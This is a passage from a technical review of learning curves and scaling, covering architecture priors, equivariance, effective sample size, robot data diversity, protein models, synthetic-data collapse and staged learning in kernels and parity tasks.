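| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The hours for the transformers are estimates, because other teams trained them on older chips and a slightly smaller image collection. An extra technique in the final ImageNet training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The best NFNet trained without extra images scored 86.8%, so the convolutional network gained a lot from scale.

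Errors in ImageNet's labels may explain part of the tie. In the 2020 experiments, the best transformer beat a large ResNet by 1.0 points on the original ImageNet labels but only 0.2 points on a cleaned-up set, so differences of a few tenths of a point near 90% accuracy mean little. The loss on held-out JFT images is better evidence, and it showed no sign of levelling off.

The early plateau of 2020 therefore looks more like a result of the particular ResNets and how they were trained than of convolution itself. Smith and colleagues found that the best network size and the best number of passes over the data both grow with the compute budget, so a network of fixed size on a fixed schedule falls behind. Their results show that any limit set by convolution lies beyond 90% accuracy on ImageNet. However, they plotted performance against computation, not dataset size, and did not repeat the 2020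 experiment on its original subsets. Their results therefore don't show how much of the earlier flattening came from network size, schedule or design.

More recent comparisons also find small differences between the architectures. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares a ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer on chest X-rays, both starting from pretrained DINOv3 networks. At the higher of two image resolutions, they were within one point of each other in all seven comparisons, and the ConvNeXt was usually slightly ahead. *DINOv3* (2025) trained both kinds of network to imitate a single model with 7 billion parameters. Imitation is better evidence of what a convolutional network can represent than of how fast it learns from raw images.

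Training different architectures on the same labeled data is a better test of the effect of architecture. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) used a linear formula to predict finger measurements from the features of frozen networks. After the same kind of training on ImageNet, the convolutional network explained 40.5% of the variation and the transformer 37.9%. Training the convolutional network on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many images, raised its figure to 45.5%. That 5-point gain was about twice the gap between the two architectures. Networks trained without category labels reached around 55%.

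With few examples, the transformer seems to plateau. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated artificial photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals with a model that gives the exact probability of every image under each category. They used these probabilities to calculate the true label probabilities and, from those, the lowest possible loss, 0.012. The table shows how far two networks' losses remained above this minimum.

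| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B) | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The transformer's loss hardly moved while the ResNet's excess loss fell to a sixth. Almost all of the transformer's remaining loss was reducible, so its flat curve over this range did not mean it had reached its limit. Training length may explain part of the stall, since Khorasani and colleagues report that the networks' remaining gap to the best possible accuracy closes with longer training. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) describes the same pattern in a physics task, where convolutional networks converged faster and Vision Transformers became more accurate only with much longer runs.

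*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) isolates the prior more cleanly, because it adds one to a transformer and leaves the rest of the network alone. The added prior encodes how patches are arranged in the image. It helped substantially when data was scarce, even in models with hundreds of millions of weights, but gave only marginal gains when both model and dataset were large. The advantage fades because the transformer learns the same spatial structure from enough images.

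### Symmetry in physics and chemistry

Convolution's assumptions hold only approximately for images, but the symmetries of physics are exact. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs transform with its inputs in this way, whatever its weights. The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each example, with the answers rotated to match.

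*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Each network received the positions of three to ten solid objects at two moments in a simulated collision and had to predict their positions at the next. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trained four networks on up to 34 million molecules to predict molecular energies and forces. One network has no built-in rotational symmetry, and the other three use increasingly rich geometric features.

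Both teams used the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss of language models, *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training data. They left out the constant floor because the answers come from deterministic calculations. The computation needed is proportional to *N* times *D*. If a team splits each computing budget optimally between *N* and *D*, the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

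| Study and network | Exponent for data (*b*) | Exponent for size (*a*) | Exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues: plain transformer | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Brehmer and colleagues: equivariant transformer | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh: plain network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh: EGNN (vectors) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh: GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
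| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh: eSEN (higher-order features) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In both studies, the data exponent of the most symmetric network is about twice that of the plain one. In the molecular task, when the amount of data limits performance, halving the loss takes about nine times as many molecules for the plain network and 2.5 times as many for eSEN.

The studies differ on whether architecture changes how fast loss falls with computation. In the collision task, the exponents for the plain and equivariant transformers are the same within their margins of error. The equivariant transformer had about half the loss at every budget, and the plain one would need roughly 13 times the computation to match it. In the molecular task the slopes differ, so the gap widens as the budget grows. Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much computation for the plain network and less than six times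 as much for eSEN.

The size exponents cause this difference. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer gained little from extra weights, which cancelled its advantage with data, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's symmetric networks gained more from both weights and data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant design needs very few weights to express falling and free movement but many more to model collisions precisely. The molecular comparison can't isolate the effect of symmetry, because its four networks also differ in other ways. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms at a time, while the others combine it from two. Raising the order of the geometric features inside eSEN also steepened its slope, although every version of eSEN is equivariant, so some of the improvement must come from richer features.

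Data augmentation closes part of the gap between plain and equivariant transformers. Brehmer and colleagues held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. On small datasets, where the networks saw each example thousands of times, a plain transformer trained on transformed copies of the examples did as well as the equivariant one. When there was enough data for the networks to see each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still reached a lower loss.

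Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their molecules, passing over them 100 times. Without augmentation, the plain network eventually overfitted and its power law broke down. Random rotations restored the power law, with the same exponent of 0.14 that it had on fresh data. eSEN's loss kept falling at a steeper rate, so the gap between the two networks continued to grow. An extra training term that scored the plain network on five rotated copies of each molecule did not improve the exponent for computation either, and it required six times as much computation per molecule. Augmentation can substitute for missing data, but neither study found that it makes up for the extra computation.

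How well training on transformed copies works also depends on the symmetry. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, using limited numbers of transformed copies. The models learned shifts and changes of scale from few copies but needed more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that stretch or shear a shape were hardest, with lower accuracy even after many copies.

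Part of the reason is that even a supposedly neutral architecture has priors, and this one's happen to suit rotation. Attention compares two points through a weighted inner product. An ordinary inner product does not change when both points rotate together, so attention already has access to the quantities needed for an answer that doesn't change under rotation. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated the shapes, the trained networks' attention patterns stayed almost the same.

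### Do priors stop mattering at scale?

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Much of the vision evidence supports this. Spatial priors helped least where data was most plentiful, and Smith and colleagues read their result as support for Sutton because sensible designs performed about equally well given enough computation and data. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removes even the patches. Its transformers treated every pixel as a separate token and still learned several vision tasks, but needed too much computation for practical use. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports a similar convergence in how closely networks match recordings of brain activity. The protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 replaced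 the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 with data augmentation.

On this view, architecture changes only *B*, which fits the curves that Hestness and colleagues measured. But real curves can cross, which is impossible if they have the same limit and exponent. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

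The strongest evidence for priors is the molecular result, where built-in symmetry goes with a steeper slope. Brehmer and colleagues offer a reason to expect a lasting benefit: an ordinary network has to search among nearly all functions, while an equivariant one searches only among those that obey the symmetry. That explains an early advantage better than a steeper slope. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations remove only three degrees of freedom, whereas a molecule of *n* atoms has about 3*n*, so the usual argument that symmetry makes the problem smaller cannot account for such a large change in the exponent, and no theory yet does.

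Equivariant networks run less efficiently on current chips, so counts of arithmetic operations can understate their training time. Brehmer and colleagues found that real training time differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same nominal count. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also measured training time in hours on identical hardware, and the more symmetric networks still had steeper slopes.

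The vision and physics results are compatible if a prior's effect depends on whether it is true. A spatial prior for images is only approximately true, and a large dataset can replace or correct it. Rotational symmetry in a molecule has no exceptions, so building it in cannot raise the lowest error a model can reach. If a plain network eventually learned the symmetry well enough, its curve should steepen until it ran parallel to the equivariant network's. This steepening did not appear in either physics study, but Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time.

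## When do extra examples add no new information?

Extra examples add little when they repeat what the training set already contains, or when they come from a different source than the cases the model will face. A learning curve plots performance against the number of examples, so a near-copy counts as much as a new case. The curve can therefore flatten because of how a team collected its data, even if the task, labels and model would allow a lower error.

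### Effective sample size

Suppose that researchers want to estimate a country's average blood pressure from *k* hospitals with *m* patients each. Patients at the same hospital resemble each other, because they live in the same area and the same staff measure them. Let σ² be the variance of the readings and *r* the correlation between two patients at the same hospital, which is also the share of the variance that comes from differences between hospitals. The sum of one hospital's readings has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ², and the average over all *km* patients has variance

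$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (m-1)\,r\big)}{km}$$

An average over *n* independent patients would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent patients that would be just as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

The table uses *r* = 0.1.

| Patients per hospital | Effective sample size, 20 hospitals | Effective sample size, 40 hospitals |
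|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 105 | 211 |
| 100 | 183 | 367 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 396 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 400 |

The cap is *k*/*r*, so only adding hospitals can raise it, and doubling the number of hospitals doubles it. Ten patients from each of 40 hospitals provide more information than 1,000 patients from each of 20, even though the second sample is 50 times larger.

The formula is exact for estimating an average but only a guide for learning, because a model learns many things at once and each has its own *r*. In eye photographs, for example, the camera's colour cast may be the same in every picture from one clinic, while burst blood vessels look different from patient to patient. A model can learn a lot about burst vessels from a thousand of that clinic's pictures, but they show the colour cast of only one camera.

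If the effective sample size replaces *n* in the first worked example, where the error was 0.04 + *n*^(−1/2), the error with 20 hospitals would level off at 11.1% however many patients each one adds. With 40 hospitals it would level off at 9.0%, and with unlimited hospitals at 4%.

### More demonstrations or more places?

Robot learning can test this idea directly because researchers choose how many examples to record in each place. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task many times, and a network called a policy learns to produce the same movements from camera images. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. The two tasks they studied in depth were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on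 its pad.

The main comparison used 120 demonstrations from each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. Policies were trained on random subsets of the environments and of the demonstrations, then scored from 0 to 1 in eight new environments with new objects. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. Extra demonstrations in the same environments helped only up to a point. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, the score levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

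The effective-sample-size formula predicts this proportionality. With *m* examples per group, the effective sample size reaches *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) of its cap, and this share does not depend on the number of groups. If 50 demonstrations per pair reach 90% of the cap, *r* is about 0.15.

Lin and colleagues then used 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments. The power laws are less certain because each was fitted to only six points, too few to also estimate a floor. The prediction that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs is therefore a long extrapolation.

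Later work mostly supports this. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study that held the number of training samples fixed while raising the number of locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved, and the policy trained in 104 locations performed almost as well as one trained in the test homes. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that task variety matters more than the number of demonstrations per task. The review *Physical AI* (2026) calls the value of diversity the most consistent finding in the field, but warns that controlled studies are still rare.

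Varied training examples help most when they vary in the same way as the test. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), going from one to 16 scenes with the same object improved performance in new scenes by 36.5 percentage points for the better of two training methods. With new objects, both methods fell below the policy they had started from, though the better one recovered as the number of scenes grew. Extra examples from one place can still help if they vary in the way the test does. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that, with 10,000 environments, increasing the number of altered versions of each scene from 5 to 20 raised the success rate under changed camera angles from 38% to 48%.

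When a robot will work in the same setting where people trained it, as on an assembly line, more demonstrations keep helping. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole, and found that the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The exponent depended on the clearance between peg and hole. According to the paper's fits, doubling the demonstrations cuts failures by 39% at a clearance of 10 millimetres but by only 12% at 4 millimetres. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate appeared to grow without bound as the clearance approached 2.35 millimetres. A camera on the robot's wrist or a better demonstrator lowered this minimum clearance, so it depends on both the sensors and the teaching, and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot lower it.

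### Protein sequences

Biological databases contain many near-copies because laboratories keep sequencing close relatives of organisms they have already studied. A protein language model learns which amino acids are likely at each position in a protein's chain, much as a language model learns which words are likely in a text. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) asked whether such models still benefit as these databases grow.

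The study used 14 existing AMPLIFY models, each with 120 million parameters. Each model was trained on a different yearly snapshot of UniRef100, a public database, from 2011 to 2024. A companion database, UniRef50, groups sequences that are at least 50% identical, so the number of groups is a rough count of distinct proteins.

| Year | Sequences (millions) | Groups of similar sequences (millions) | Groups per 100 sequences |
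|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 31 |
| 2018 | 133.9 | 30.1 | 22 |
| 2021 | 262.1 | 49.1 | 19 |
| 2024 | 390.8 | 63.8 | 16 |

The number of sequences grew 34-fold over the period, but the number of groups grew only 17-fold.

Spinner and colleagues tested the models on 213 datasets from ProteinGym, a collection of experiments in which biologists altered a protein in many ways and measured how well each variant worked. In the first test, they gave the models no measurements. They ranked the variants by the probability the model gave each sequence, then compared this ranking with the measured one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the second test, they used some of the measurements to fit a linear formula that predicts how well a variant works from the model's internal features.

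The average correlation without labels never exceeded 0.38. It rose and fell from year to year, and dropped between 2018 and 2021 although the database almost doubled. With labels for 10% of the variants it reached 0.52, and with 80% about 0.675, with little difference between the 2011 model and the 2024 model. The averages hide different trends:

| Test | Effect of newer, larger pretraining data |
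|---|---|
| Proteins with few known relatives (35 datasets) | Generally worse |
| Proteins with a medium number or many (178 datasets) | Generally better |
| Effect of variants on the whole organism (73 datasets) | Steadily better |
| Stability, activity, expression and binding (140 datasets) | Up and down, no clear trend |
| β-lactamase, no labels | Correlation up from about 0.25 to above 0.6 |
| β-lactamase, labels from one earlier experiment | Flat at about 0.6 |

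β-lactamase is a well-studied bacterial protein with four datasets, collected between 2012 and 2015. Labels from a single experiment were worth about as much as the growth of the sequence database up to 2020. With two or three labelled experiments, the predictions beat every model that used no labels.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, since their performance still depends on which sequences the training data contain. The results for β-lactamase and for proteins with many relatives support this. The overall curve is weaker evidence because it is irregular, which does not show that more data will help. Each snapshot has only one training run, so some of the ups and downs may be due to chance. The models are also all the same size, and a larger one might have made better use of the later data.

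Experimental noise may also be a simpler explanation for the flat β-lactamase result with labels. The four experiments measured nearly the same variants, so the score of a formula fitted to one and tested on another depends partly on how well the experiments agree, and noise puts a ceiling on that agreement. More pretraining data cannot raise the ceiling, but averaging several experiments can, and the scores did improve with each added experiment.

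New kinds of input may help more than new sequences. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) notes that giving a sequence model a protein's three-dimensional structure as well improves its predictions without labels.

### Training data from the wrong distribution

A model can also stop improving because its training examples follow a different distribution from the test cases, for example when they leave out a group that the test includes. Suppose a clinic's training set contains only adults, but 10% of its future patients are children. If the model misdiagnoses 30% of the children, those errors add three percentage points to the overall error rate, and training on more adults may not reduce them.

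A plateau measured on data from one source is therefore weak evidence about performance elsewhere. In an early example from 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, and reported accuracy similar to that of specialists. They also measured a learning curve on random subsets of a set of 103,698 images, recording the network's specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared) when it was set to catch 97% of diseased eyes. The review *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* tabulates the results, apparently as percentages of the specificity reached with the full set.

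| Training images | Specificity relative to the full set |
|---|---|
| 207 | 38% |
| 2,073 | 61% |
| 10,369 | 77% |
| 20,739 | 86% |
| 41,479 | 98% |
| 51,849 | 100% |
| 62,218 | 96% |
| 103,698 | 100% |

The review concludes that about 60,000 images may be enough for maximum performance. But the training and test images both came from EyePACS, an American screening collection, so the curve shows where adding EyePACS images stopped improving performance on EyePACS images. Scores at the larger training sizes also vary by four points, which could hide a small continuing gain.

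Developers have since used much larger and more varied collections. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a survey, Ting and colleagues trained and validated a system on 494,661 retinal images from several ethnic groups. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes a system trained on 2.3 million photographs and tested on Indigenous Australians. Scores change with the population; the survey mentions a commercial system that cleared 91% of healthy patients in an American trial and 84% in a Dutch one. These systems also differ from the 2016 network in design and test data, so they do not show how much the additional images contributed or whether 60,000 would be enough for a varied population.

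### Synthetic data

In other cases the training data cover the right inputs but give the wrong answers. Synthetic (model-generated) data often have this fault. Developers use them because labels are expensive and human-written text is finite.

The resulting floor is easy to derive for a method that minimises squared error. Suppose that a share *p* of the training examples give answers that are off by *c*, and the rest are right apart from random noise. With unlimited data the method learns the average answer, which is off by *pc*, so its squared error is *p*²*c*². Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, worked this out in detail for linear regression. For *n* examples in total, *d* input features and label noise with variance σ², the error above the irreducible part is approximately

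$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where *c*² is now the average squared difference between the real and the synthetic answers. The first term shrinks as *n* grows and the second does not. Dohmatob and colleagues call the result strong model collapse, and count as synthetic any data from a distribution other than the test distribution. The table shows the error for *d* = 100 and σ² = *c*² = 1. It includes a small term that the short formula leaves out.

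| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.0100 |

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% of synthetic data can cause a plateau. The error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% the plateau would be hardly noticeable before a million examples, whereas at 10% the curve is almost flat by 100,000.

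They also proved a version of the result for a simplified neural network, in which the effect is often worse for larger models. In experiments with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the curves slowed and eventually levelled off. They also trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Mixing in stories from another GPT-2 slowed the improvement. They expected a plateau there too, but did not observe one.

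The same formula shows when synthetic data help. With *d* = 100 and σ² = 1 as before, but better synthetic data (*c*² = 0.1), a team that has 1,000 real examples and adds 1,000 synthetic ones reduces its error from 0.111 to 0.079. If it has 10,000 and adds 10,000, the error rises from 0.010 to 0.030. Synthetic data reduce noise but add bias, and the bias matters more when there are enough real examples that the noise is already small.

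Dohmatob and colleagues found that giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if that weight shrinks to zero. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) found that changing the order of training can also remove it when stochastic gradient descent sees each example only once. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the synthetic ones keep pulling the model's weights away from the right answer, and a floor proportional to *p*² remains. If all the synthetic examples come first, each later real example removes part of the bias, and with enough real data the error above the irreducible part goes to zero.

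Li and Zou also show that this two-stage training beats training on the real data alone exactly when the weights from the synthetic stage lead to lower expected error than the original weights would after training on the same real examples. Synthetic data therefore help by reducing error that would remain after training on the available real data alone. The result is for linear regression, and it requires the team to know which examples are synthetic.

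Much of the public worry concerns a different curve, which plots error against generations of models, each trained on the output of the last. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, only one of which concerns the shape of the learning curve. They argue that many of the alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data at each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that this works for sufficiently well-behaved models but that some others still collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested only one to three generations and found that performance held up with 10–20% synthetic data and worsened as the share rose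 towards 50%.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on a single generation of synthetic data in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, comparing ordinary web text with synthetic text that a model had either rephrased from web pages or written from scratch as textbooks.

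- A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at the larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%.
- Rephrased text alone was no better than web text.
- Textbooks alone were clearly worse. For models with a billion parameters, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not.
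- Rephrasing by a model with 8 billion parameters gave better training text than rephrasing by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion gave no further gain.

They also fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and projected that every mixture would reach a lower final loss than web text alone, the opposite of what *p*²*c*² seems to predict.

The two results can both be right, because the theory assumes that the real data match the test. Kang and colleagues' real data did not, since they trained on unfiltered web pages but tested on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of text. If web text pulled a prediction one unit too high and rephrased text pulled it two units too low, the errors would cancel in a mixture with one third rephrased text, though either source alone would leave a floor. Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the web text was the closest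 match to the test in single-word frequencies. They also projected the floors by extrapolating well beyond the models they trained, and they measured mainly loss, so a mixture that lowers the loss might still weaken a skill that the loss barely reflects.

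## Why do some curves stay flat and then improve again?

A learning curve can flatten because the model does not yet have enough examples to improve further. If the error starts to fall again with more data, the flat stretch was an intermediate plateau. The next improvement may depend on a skill that rarely appears in the data, a pattern with many unknown parts, or a combination of inputs that gives no benefit until the model has found all of it. Some flat stretches also come from how researchers score the answers.

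### Rare skills

Suppose one example in 10,000 requires a certain skill, and a model needs 100 such examples to learn it. Its performance on those cases will stay flat until it has trained on about a million examples. In general, if a skill appears with frequency *p* and takes τ encounters to learn, the model needs about τ/*p* training examples in total.

The plateau ends fairly abruptly. The chance that the training set contains at least 100 cases of the skill rises from 1% at about 780,000 examples to 99% at about 1.25 million. If one case were enough, as in the counting model, the chance would rise from 1% at about 100 examples to 99% at about 46,000.

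If the model's error on these cases falls from 50% to zero, its overall error falls by only 0.005 percentage points.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of learning curves on this idea. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, that the network learns the most frequently used ones first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. The table shows the result if skill number *k* comes up with probability 0.61/*k*² and takes 100 encounters to learn.

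| Training examples | Skills learned | Cases that need an unlearned skill | Cases that need the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 2.5% | 0.097% |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.78% | 0.010% |
| 10,000,000 | 246 | 0.25% | 0.001% |

The total error follows the same power law as the counting model, and its curve looks smooth because each drop is small compared with the remaining error. The 78th skill comes up in one case in 10,000, so its curve stays flat for the first million examples while the total error falls below 1%.

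Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the answer was the parity of three bits specific to that subtask. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the total loss fell roughly as the predicted power law. The loss on each subtask stayed high until the training set reached a certain size, then dropped. That size was smaller for more frequent subtasks.

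The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. That fits the theory only if most tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the abrupt drops may also be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

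*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency only if training uses plain stochastic gradient descent, where a rare skill produces a proportionally weaker signal. In the paper's alternative, the "domino" model, the network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. With the frequencies in the table, the original theory predicts that the hundredth skill would take 10,000 times as many training steps as the first, while the domino model predicts 100 times as many.

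The idea that smooth averages hide jumps has held up better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed. It also describes work on copies of language models saved at different points in training, in which the models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

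Novikov warns that averaging the curves of different learners or skills can also create a plateau. Suppose half of all training runs learn a task at around 10,000 examples and the other half at around 100,000. The average curve then flattens halfway up, although no single run performs at that level.

### Stages in kernel regression

Mathematicians can calculate when stages appear for kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input from the labels of similar training examples. A function called the kernel measures similarity. Each kernel has a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the method's predictions are weighted sums of them. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that indicates how readily the method fits it.

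*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) splits the target function into these patterns and derives a learning curve for each one. An extra example reduces the error by a larger percentage for patterns with larger eigenvalues, so the method learns those first.

The stages are clearest when many patterns share an eigenvalue, as happens when the inputs have *d* independent coordinates and the kernel treats all directions alike. There are then *d* linear patterns, about *d*²/2 quadratic ones (squares and products of two coordinates) and about *d*³/6 cubic ones. The method learns each group when the number of examples reaches roughly the number of patterns in it, much as solving for 20 unknowns takes 20 equations. In an experiment with 20 coordinates, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210.

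With more coordinates, the groups differ more in size. For 1,000 coordinates, there are 1,000 linear patterns, 500,500 quadratic ones and about 167 million cubic ones. If half of the target's variance is linear and half is cubic, the error falls by about half within the first tens of thousands of examples. There is then little lasting improvement until the training set reaches tens of millions of examples.

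The half that the method has not learned also disturbs what it is learning. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, show that while the method learns group *L*, all later groups act like random errors in the labels. The effective noise is

$$\sigma^2 + \sum_{K>L} v_K$$

where σ² is the variance of the real label noise and *v_K* is the target's variance in group *K*. In the example, the cubic half acts as noise while the method fits linear and quadratic patterns. Near 500,500 examples, the error can therefore rise for a while, for the same reason as in least squares when examples and features are equal in number. The usual remedy, a penalty on complex solutions, also blurs the stages. In the experiment with 20 coordinates, a stronger penalty suppressed the sharp drops.

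Canatar and colleagues find that patterns with an eigenvalue of zero act as noise at every stage. The kernel method cannot learn them from any amount of data, so they also leave a permanent approximation error.

These results apply to neural networks because an extremely wide network, trained under certain conditions, makes the same predictions as kernel regression. In Bordelon and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks followed the theory closely. One with 500 units in each hidden layer began to learn a quadratic target only after about 200 examples, and it did not learn a target of degree four at any training set size they tried. The theory assumes a fixed set of patterns, but most networks change their internal features during training, which can shorten a plateau, as the next examples show.

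### Functions that give no partial clues

Parity is a hard case because finding part of the answer does not help. Suppose a label is the parity of 3 particular bits out of 50. A model that uses only two of those bits, or the wrong three, predicts no better than chance. In this case, 25 examples are almost always enough to determine the rule, and a small number is also enough in the parity task that Wikum and colleagues constructed.

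Gradient descent needs far more examples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. All of them could learn the task. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, and that power rose with the number of relevant bits. Most of the curves showed no visible progress for a long time, then a rapid fall in error. Every step used new examples, so the plateau in training steps was also a plateau in the amount of data.

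The networks weren't searching at random. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet none of a million training runs finished much sooner than usual. The time to success also varied little between different streams of examples when the starting weights were the same. Barak and colleagues explain that the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits, and training gradually amplifies this difference. The loss and error rate do not show this progress until the network has combined all the relevant bits. Two of the 15 kinds of network had no plateau, so whether one appears depends on the model as well as the task.

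Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how much of a function a network has to find at once. Take two functions of inputs *z₁* to *z₄* that are each +1 or −1, hidden among *d* inputs in total:

$$h_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\qquad h_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The function *h₂* is a parity. In *h₁*, *z₁* by itself correlates with the answer, so a network can find it without the other inputs. Once the network has *z₁*, the term *z₁z₂* makes *z₂* easier to find, and so on. The *leap* of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for *h₁* and 4 for *h₂*.

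Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps, each with a new example, grows as *d* to the power of the leap minus one, or as *d* itself when the leap is one. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, *h₁* takes around 100 steps and *h₂* around a million. They proved a version of this for one class of functions and for two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about the training.

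One of their experiments shows the plateaus clearly. The target had four terms, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs respectively. The network learned the first term in roughly *d* steps, the second and third in roughly *d*³ each, and the last in roughly *d*⁴. The error dropped each time it learned a term.

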